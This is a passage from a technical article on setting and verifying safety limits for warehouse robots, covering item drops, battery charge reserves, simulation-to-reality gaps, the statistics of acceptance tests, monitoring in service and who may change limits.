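Hudson and colleagues also tested a new planner that uses a learned model of the risk of each attempt, assigning shelves at random to it or the old planner. The new planner averaged 326 items an hour, compared with 308 for the old one. It allows riskier attempts when arriving shelves are nearly full and work is slow. The test compared speeds, so it doesn't show whether drops increased.

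### When a drop can have a price

The items on these shelves are held in by elastic bands, which the robot has to pull aside. In 4.8 per cent of attempts, the bands still covered part of the opening. The robot carried on because 60 per cent of these attempts succeeded. But these attempts also caused 19 per cent of all falls, and about 15 per cent of them ended with an item on the floor. Carrying on therefore produced roughly four successful stows for each fall, which is worthwhile only if the harm from one fall, including the time someone spends retrieving the item, is less than the benefit of about four stows. Hudson and colleagues say that the robot's behaviour in these cases needs to change as the system grows.

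A designer can also set the suction threshold in GOMP-ST by assigning each drop a time penalty. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.5 saves 0.76 seconds per transfer but causes one drop in 60 transfers, so the lower setting is better if the penalty is more than about 46 seconds of the arm's time. This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single drop. The choice between 0.5 and 0.95 is much clearer, because the higher setting is better only if the penalty is less than about a quarter of a second.

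This reasoning works if the item is replaceable, nobody can be hurt and the price includes the clean-up. Other loads need stricter treatment.

| Load | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cartons of clothing in a fenced cell | Price in the reward | The site can count the cost of retrieval and refunds |
| Books and electronics | Price, plus acceleration and grip limits for each type | The damage may be invisible until a customer complains |
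| Glass jars | Separate constraint on drops, plus an acceleration limit | Fragments can cut the person who clears them up and contaminate other goods |
| Corrosive or toxic chemicals | Keep them away from the arm, or prohibit any motion beyond a tested grip limit | One leak can injure people or close the area |
| Anything heavy above a person | Prohibition on moving it there | No rate of falling loads is acceptable |

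Glass needs its own limit because a site can meet a general limit while dropping a large share of its glass. If 1 item in 100 is glass, a site that drops 1 glass item in 20 can still meet a limit of 1 drop per 1,000 items, as long as it drops few of the others. The simplest control for chemicals is to screen items before they reach the robot. In the stowing system, a person checks each item before feeding it to the robot and keeps out liquids.

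No suction model is reliable enough to protect someone standing under a load. Lee and colleagues' model missed failures in 8 per cent of cases. The site therefore has to keep people out of the space below the load or stop the arm from carrying anything over them.

### Keeping enough charge to reach a charger

A limit on average charge is useless, because a fleet that averages 60 per cent can still contain a robot with nothing left. Each robot must always have enough energy to reach a charger and wait its turn:

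$$E_t \;\ge\; P_d\, t_c(x_t) \;+\; P_w\, t_q \;+\; M$$

Here $E_t$ is the energy left at time $t$, $P_d$ is the power the robot uses while driving, and $t_c(x_t)$ is the driving time from its position $x_t$ to a charger. $P_w$ is the power the robot uses while waiting, $t_q$ is the expected queueing time, and $M$ is a margin for errors.

Suppose a robot has a 1,000 Wh battery and uses 200 W while driving and 60 W while waiting. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If it is a 10-minute drive from the charger and is likely to queue for 15 minutes, it needs 33 Wh for the trip and 15 Wh for the queue, or about 48 Wh. A fixed reserve of 20 per cent holds back 200 Wh, which is 152 Wh more. At 200 W, that is about 46 minutes of driving lost in every charging cycle.

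The robot must also check the reserve before it accepts a task. With 120 Wh left, it can take a 20-minute job that ends 10 minutes from the charger, because the job uses 67 Wh and the reserve is 48 Wh. If a heavy load raises its power to 300 W, the job uses 100 Wh and the robot must refuse it.

| Method | What it requires | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, such as 20 per cent | A charge gauge | Anyone can check it | Wastes capacity near a charger and can send many robots to charge at once |
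| Reserve that depends on position | A map and estimates of power, travel time and queues | Holds back only what the trip needs | Fails if a jam or a heavy load makes the estimates wrong |
| Learned charging schedule | A simulator or records of demand | Can charge in quiet periods and spread out visits | Offers no guarantee, especially in situations missing from training |

Even a large fixed reserve can be too small if many robots need to charge at once. Suppose 20 of these robots start work fully charged at 6:00 and share four chargers, each of which takes an hour to fill a battery. All 20 reach 20 per cent at about 10:00. They arrive at the chargers with 167 Wh, enough for less than three hours of waiting. The last eight robots wait three or four hours, so they run out of charge in the queue. The chargers have enough capacity for all 20 robots if their visits are spread out. A scheduler,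 learned or not, can arrange this by sending some robots to charge early.

The methods therefore work best together. The schedule decides when each robot charges and for how long, and the reserve overrides the schedule if a robot's charge is about to fall too low. A learned policy can't be relied on to keep the reserve by itself, partly because discounting gives it little incentive to recharge early.

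### Allowing for ageing, load and queues

The 48 Wh leaves no margin. The next table repeats the calculation for an aged battery, a heavy load and a long queue.

| | Good conditions | Poor conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Battery capacity | 1,000 Wh | 800 Wh |
| Ten-minute drive | 33 Wh | 50 Wh, at 300 W |
| Queue | 15 Wh, for 15 minutes | 45 Wh, for 45 minutes |
| Error in the charge gauge | None | 24 Wh, or 3 per cent of capacity |
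| Reserve needed | 48 Wh | 119 Wh |
| Reserve as a share of capacity | 5% | 15% |

In poor conditions, a fixed 20 per cent reserve holds back only 41 Wh more than needed, or about eight minutes of driving at 300 W, so most of the 46 minutes is lost. The site can recover some of it by letting robots book a charger before they leave. They then don't need to reserve energy for a queue, and the total reserve needed falls to 74 Wh.

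The software must also update its value for the battery's capacity as the battery ages. If the capacity has fallen to 800 Wh but the software still assumes 1,000 Wh, it will calculate a 12 per cent charge as 120 Wh and treat it as sufficient, although the battery holds only 96 Wh.

A site can estimate the margin from records of past trips to the charger, but rare delays limit this method. If 200 robots each charge five times a day, a reserve that covers 999 trips in 1,000 strands an average of one robot a day. To strand a robot about once in three years, the reserve would have to cover all but one trip in a million, and few sites have enough records to estimate that. Staff therefore need a way to move a robot with a flat battery.

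### Research on charging schedules

Research on warehouse planning has given little attention to battery limits. *Job Scheduling with Battery Recharging Constraints* (2026) cites an earlier review which found that fewer than 4 per cent of planning papers on mobile robots explicitly addressed battery limits. Exceptions include a method that chooses routes and charging times together for electric forklifts, and one that schedules automated vehicles when every charge has a fixed set-up time.

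Set-up time discourages short charging visits. If docking takes 5 minutes, an hour of charging takes 65 minutes in one visit but 90 minutes in six. However, short visits can fit into gaps between tasks, when the robot would have been idle anyway.

Energy use also depends on traffic. If a robot with the power figures above drives for half of a ten-hour shift and waits for the other half, it uses 1,300 Wh, 23 per cent of it while waiting. A better route planner can therefore save energy by reducing waiting, even if the robots drive just as far. A jam can also use up part of the reserve, since a robot stuck for 30 minutes on the way to the charger uses another 30 Wh.

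*Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions* (2025) trained a policy to decide when warehouse robots should charge and for how long. Giving the policy more freedom allowed larger improvements but made training less stable. A team might therefore start with a few fixed options, such as charging to 60, 80 or 100 per cent, and add more only if training stays stable.

Batteries also wear out faster if robots charge them quickly or leave them standing nearly full. *Fleet-Level Battery-Health-Aware Scheduling for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) includes both effects in a weighted sum, along with waiting for chargers, uneven use of the robots and lateness, which has the largest weight. A weighted sum suits these measures because a company can price them, but flat batteries still need a separate limit.

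That study's simulated warehouse measures 100 by 50 metres, and its robots move at 1 metre per second. Even the longest trip to a charger takes about 2.5 minutes and uses 0.5 per cent of the battery, while a single task uses between 2 and 8 per cent. In a building of this size, a battery reserve that varies with the robot's position saves little compared with a fixed reserve set for the farthest corner. It is more important to check that the robot can finish its next task and then wait for a charger.

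## Testing the robot before release and watching it in service

A limit on grip or a reserve of charge is only a calculation until someone measures what the robot does. A sensible acceptance procedure has five steps:

1. Turn each requirement into its own measurement.
2. Compare candidate policies at the same level of safety.
3. Test the chosen policy in simulation with different layouts, loads, crowds and sensor faults.
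4. Run it on the real floor with someone ready to stop it.
5. Release it in stages.

The team should write down the pass marks before it sees any results, because it will be tempted to relax them if the robot narrowly fails.

### Measuring each requirement separately

A robot can complete its task and still hit things on the way. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings, and counted "dirty successes", in which the robot reached its goal but collided with something. The robot with the highest success rate also had the highest rate of dirty successes. A total collision count would not reveal this problem, because it combines successful and failed runs. Depending on the robot, successful runs contained between 1.2 and 42.1 per cent of all collision steps, and failed runs contained the rest. A test report should therefore list collisions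 separately for successful and failed runs.

Test results also depend on how the team defines a collision. One robot's dirty-success rate was 41.7 per cent by the simulator's collision flag and 6.4 per cent under another definition. The team can compare results from training, testing and service only if it uses the same definition in all three.

Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, suggest a useful way to score a run. Safety requirements must hold at every step, the robot must reach its target, and comfort requirements should hold as often as possible but don't affect whether the run passes. A hospital robot could therefore never make up for a collision or a missed delivery with a smooth ride.

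### Comparing policies at equal safety

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site allows at most 4 contacts per 1,000 hours. Policy P delivers 84 totes an hour with 4 contacts per 1,000 hours, and policy Q delivers 92 with 5.5. If the team subtracts 5 totes from the hourly rate for each contact per 1,000 hours, Q scores 64.5 and P scores 64. But Q breaks the limit, so the team retrains it until it also makes 4 contacts. If Q then delivers 80 totes an hour, P is the better policy for this site. Both policies must also stay within the limits on drops, charge and queues, because otherwise one could achieve a higher delivery rate by dropping more totes.

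A low average cost can mislead too. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* compared seven methods in simulation, where cost was the number of time steps the robot spent within half a metre of an obstacle. RCPO had the lowest average cost, 1.17 per run, against 1.52 for the researchers' own method, VIA, but it collided in 4.0 per cent of runs, compared with 1.7 per cent for VIA. A collision ended the run, so a robot that crashed early stopped adding to its cost. The difference in collisions is small compared with the variation between repeated trainings, so it doesn't prove that VIA is safer.

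### Varying the simulation

The simulated tests should include conditions somewhat worse than the site expects:

- *Layout*: narrower aisles, moved chargers and blocked lanes.
- *Load*: the heaviest permitted load, an off-centre load and no load.
- *Crowding*: more people and more robots than on a normal day.
- *Sensor faults*: a dirty scanner, a frozen camera image and late position data.

If a robot is tested under four conditions, such as load and aisle width, with five levels of each, there are 625 combinations, but 25 well-chosen ones cover every pair of levels for any two conditions. Those 25 would include, for example, the heaviest load in the narrowest aisle. The test report should show the worst results as well as the average.

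The simulator's settings can change the results more than the policy does. *Successful but Unsafe* compared a setting that lets a robot slide along an obstacle with one that blocks it. Collisions occurred in 4.0 to 8.0 per cent of steps with sliding and in 13.9 to 62.4 per cent with blocking. A real robot that hits a rack may slide or be blocked, so the team should test both settings.

Policies can also learn to depend on errors in the simulator. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) gives the example of shortcuts through space that a real robot couldn't enter. Comparing the simulated routes with a survey of the building would catch these shortcuts. The same paper cites evidence that simpler simulators sometimes prepare robots better for real navigation, so adding detail to the simulator won't always help.

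### How far simulation differs from reality

The VIA policy collided in 1.7 per cent of simulated runs and in 8.0 per cent of 500 runs on a physical robot in a laboratory with the same layout. Its success rate fell from 98.3 per cent in simulation to 90.0 per cent in the laboratory. The simulated robot was a TurtleBot3 and the physical one was a Clearpath Jackal, so the change of robot may explain some of the gap.

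The researchers also calculated how much small sensor errors could alter the policy's commands, and checked whether the resulting movements would hit anything. In simulation, 99.1 per cent of moments passed this check, compared with 99.2 per cent on the real robot. A collision takes up only a few moments of a run, so this figure can stay near 100 per cent while collisions increase almost fivefold. A site that accepted robots based on this figure would have missed the increase.

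Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, studied several vehicles sharing a road network, a setting closer to a warehouse fleet. They trained policies in a simple simulator, then tested them in that simulator, in a digital twin (a more realistic simulation based on logs from the real vehicles) and on physical vehicles at 1:18 scale. They did 27 runs in each environment, each with three vehicles and lasting 18 seconds.

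| Average result | Simple simulator | Digital twin | Physical vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions between vehicles per 100 m | 0.37 | 2.10 | 4.49 |
| Metres driven outside the lane per 100 m | 45.99 | 38.80 | 41.09 |
| Speed (m/s) | 0.759 | 0.771 | 0.728 |

The collision rate rose twelvefold between the simple simulator and the physical vehicles, although lane keeping improved. The digital twin and the physical vehicles had an additional controller that smoothed the steering, which explains the better lane keeping. Even with the same controller, the collision rate doubled from the digital twin to the physical vehicles. These rates are rough, since the simple simulator's rate of 0.37 represents only about four collisions over about 1.1 kilometres.

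Beerwerth and colleagues also tried five physical vehicles, but the vehicles collided so often that the team limited the benchmark to three. A policy that works with a few robots may therefore fail when the fleet grows.

The usual remedy for the gap between the simulator and the real robot is *domain randomisation*, training in many versions of the simulator with different friction, masses and delays. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested it in five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a four-legged robot. The policies met their cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines. One reason is that training only keeps the average cost across the simulated versions within the limit, and the real machine may resemble one of the worse versions.

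Their own method adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulated versions predict different outcomes. This discourages the robot from entering situations that the simulator predicts poorly. The resulting policies met the limit on both machines, but 15 trials can't establish a low violation rate. The designer also has to choose the size of the penalty.

A robot can also perform better in reality than in simulation. In *GASE* (2026), a navigation policy succeeded more often on the real robot because the simulator treated collisions more strictly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out that the gap is made up of many smaller ones, each from a different physical effect. A site therefore can't multiply its simulated contact rate by a standard factor to predict the real one. It has to run the same policy in simulation and on the real robot, and compare contacts, drops and energy use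 separately.

### Supervised running and staged release

When a supervisor stops the robot in time to prevent a collision, the log doesn't show that one would have happened. *CostNav* (2025) tested a pavement delivery robot in eight scenarios, using a policy trained in simulation. In two of them, the operator halted the robot before the collision was complete, so the log understated its severity. The paper therefore estimated the missing impacts, in one case by assuming that the 50-kilogram robot would have hit at about 1 m/s and bounced back at nearly the same speed. A warehouse team should likewise count every intervention as a contact unless a replay shows that the robot would have stopped by itself.

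A site might release a new policy in stages, starting with five robots at night, then moving to one zone during the day, and then extending it to the whole building. The first five robots should work in a small area, at the density the full fleet will reach, because spreading them across an empty floor would make the first stage too easy. Each stage needs a condition for going back, and the old policy has to stay installed so that staff can restore it within minutes.

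### How much evidence a limit needs

If contacts happen at a steady rate of $r$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $N$ hours is $e^{-rN}$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of $r$ that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$e^{-rN} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

A test of 750 hours without a contact supports a limit of 4 contacts per 1,000 hours, but it would reject many good robots. A robot that averages 1 contact per 1,000 hours has only a 47 per cent chance of passing. A longer test that permits a few contacts can support the same limit and reject fewer good robots.

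| Contacts permitted | Test hours needed for a limit of 4 per 1,000 | Chance that a robot with a true rate of 1 per 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 47% |
| 1 | 1,186 | 67% |
| 3 | 1,939 | 87% |
| 5 | 2,628 | 95% |

The team has to choose a row before the test starts. If it instead restarts the clock after each contact and waits for 750 hours without one, every robot will pass eventually. A fleet of 200 robots with a true rate of exactly 4 contacts per 1,000 robot-hours would need about 4,800 robot-hours on average to pass, which is one day of continuous operation. Testing many policies causes a similar problem. If 20 policies are all exactly at the limit, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes a 750-hour test.

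Some limits apply to the share of shifts with a violation instead of the rate of contacts. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) converts counts of clean and violating runs into a degree of confidence. The method starts by treating every possible share of clean runs as equally likely. After $s$ clean runs and $v$ violating ones, the confidence that the true share is at least $p$ is the part of a $\mathrm{Beta}(s+1,\,v+1)$ distribution that lies above $p$. If a site wants 98 per cent of shifts to be free of contacts, 148 clean shifts with no violations give 95 per cent confidence. If one shift has a contact, the test needs 235 shifts in all.

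These calculations assume that the rate is steady, that one contact doesn't make another more likely, that the sensors catch every contact, and that the test resembles normal service. Each assumption can fail:

- A fleet of 200 robots completes 750 hours in less than four hours, so it could pass on one quiet morning.
- If the sensors miss half the contacts, 750 clean hours support a limit of only 8 per 1,000.
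- If a robot makes 1 contact per 1,000 hours for 48 weeks and 10 during a four-week peak, its yearly average is 1.7, but it runs at two and a half times the limit when the building is fullest.

After a site installs new racking, resurfaces its aisles or adds robots, operating hours logged before the change no longer show that the robot meets the limit under the new conditions.

### Claims that no trial can support

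A site would need three million operating hours without a serious injury to support a limit of one per million hours. Five robots working 20 hours a day would take about 82 years to reach that total.

Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies the zero-failure formula to a limit of 7.1 failures per billion miles and doubles the result as a safety factor, which gives 844 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that existing test fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to show low enough rates of deaths and injuries, and concluded that developers would need other ways to demonstrate safety.

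The claim about serious injuries therefore has to depend on engineering controls such as the certified stop, which engineers can test far more often than accidents happen. Suppose someone steps into a robot's path once every 1,000 hours, and a serious injury happens only if the stop then fails. If the stop works in all of 3,000 staged trials, the same rule puts its failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, which gives less than one serious injury per million hours.

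This argument holds only if the staged trials include worn brakes, wet floors and people who approach from awkward angles. The policy affects how often people end up in the robot's path, so the team has to measure that frequency again after retraining.

### Warning signs in service

Staff usually find signs that a policy is meeting its objective in the wrong way by comparing two figures, because either one alone may look good.

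| What to watch | Warning pattern | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety stops and filter interventions | Deliveries hold steady, but interventions per trip rise | The policy drives too fast and leaves the braking to the filter |
| Near misses | Near misses fall, but contacts don't | The robot keeps clear of racks in open areas and still cuts blind corners, or a sensor has become less sensitive |
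| Unreported drops | The robot reports fewer drops, but staff find as many items on the floor | The new policy drops items in ways that its sensor misses |
| Charge on arrival at the charger | The average is stable, but the lowest 1 per cent of readings fall | Some robots take one job too many, or their batteries have aged |
| Queues at human stations | Queues get shorter, and so do the pauses between picks | People are keeping the queue short by working faster |
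| Injuries by severity | Lost-time injuries fall, but strains and light-duty cases rise | The robots have replaced heavy work with repetitive work, or managers are moving injured people to lighter duties |

The last pattern resembles what Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found at Amazon's robotic sites. The site should also ask pickers about pain and fatigue before they lead to recorded injuries.

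Staff can estimate unreported drops from two independent counts. Suppose the robots log 40 drops in a week, cleaners find 50 dropped items, and 20 items appear in both records. The robots logged 20 of the cleaners' 50 items, or 40 per cent. If they logged the same share of all drops, there were about 100 in total. The two records contain 70 different drops, which leaves about 30 that nobody recorded. The estimate will be too low if the robots and the cleaners tend to miss the same items, such as small ones under racks.

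Alarms need enough data to separate a real change from chance. If 200 robots each work 20 hours a day and make 4 contacts per 1,000 robot-hours, they will make 16 contacts on an average day. Chance alone will produce a day with 28 or more once or twice a year, so such a day is worth investigating immediately. A lasting rise to 20 a day is hard to spot in daily figures. It adds 28 to the weekly total, which normally varies by about 11 in either direction, so it should show up within a week or two.

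### Who may change a limit

Managers are most likely to want looser limits during peak season, when conditions least resemble those of the original test. A shift manager should be able to slow the robots, tighten a limit or take machines off the floor without asking anyone. Loosening a limit should require approval from someone who isn't judged on throughput, normally the safety manager, who should first consult the people who would be harmed. For a limit on picking pace, those are the pickers or their representative. Nobody at the site should be able to loosen a prohibition. The stopping distance, for example, comes from a risk assessment, which the manufacturer or integrator would have to redo.

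A site can avoid most urgent requests by agreeing on its peak settings months earlier and testing them with the extra robots and temporary staff it expects. Any other loosening should expire automatically after a few days. The record of a change should contain:

- the old and new limits, with their units
- who asked for the change, who approved it and why
- the evidence that the new limit is acceptable
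- the versions of the policy and the safety software
- the expiry date, and the reading that would cancel the change sooner

Changing a limit after training may not change how the robot drives. An ordinary policy uses the limit only during training, so lowering it from 4 to 3 in a configuration file changes only the alarm threshold. A policy that receives an updated multiplier as part of its state will respond to the new limit, so the team has to test it over the whole range of limits that managers can enter.

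| Change | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| A tighter limit that the current policy already meets | A check of recent records |
| A tighter limit that the policy doesn't meet | Retraining, then retesting |
| A looser limit, to gain output | Approval, retraining and retesting |
| New racking, floor surface or fleet size | Simulated and supervised retesting, and retraining if the policy fails |
| Worn brakes or ageing batteries | New measurements of stopping distance and charge reserve |
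| A new contact sensor or a new definition of a contact | A period with both old and new counts, then a new limit if they differ |
| A retrained policy on an unchanged site | Retesting, even if the limits are the same |

### Testing an updated policy on old records

Teams that retrain often may want a cheaper test than a new supervised trial. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, estimate a new policy's cost from records of the current one. They weight each recorded run by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions, relative to the current policy. The new policy is deployed only if an upper bound on its estimated cost is within the limit. The bound remains valid however often the team checks it, so the team can stop collecting data as soon as the policy passes.

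Because of the weights, the method works only for small changes to the policy. Suppose the current policy takes a corner fast 20 per cent of the time and the new one would do so 40 per cent of the time. A run with one fast corner then counts double, but a run with ten counts 1,024 times, so a few such runs would dominate the estimate. The method also can't evaluate an action that the current policy never takes, so it doesn't work if that policy always chooses the same action in the same situation.

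Each update creates another chance for a bad policy to pass. In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess capped the chance that any policy would ever break the limit at 10 per cent. They reserved 2.5 percentage points for the starting policy and spread the other 7.5 over later updates in shrinking shares (a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on), so the total never exceeded the cap. Across three tasks with 20 repetitions each, the method stayed within the cap and earned more reward than the other safe methods. However, a second simulator stood in for the real site in these tests. The method also assumes that the site stays the same, so it can't replace a new trial after the layout changes.

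A site whose robots make far fewer contacts than the limit allows needs a stricter test, because each update in a series could pass while bringing contacts closer to the limit. Berducci and Grosu accept an update only when they are highly confident that safety has not got worse. The site should also compare each update with the policy it first released, since contacts could rise by more than 60 per cent over ten updates if the test misses a 5 per cent increase each time.
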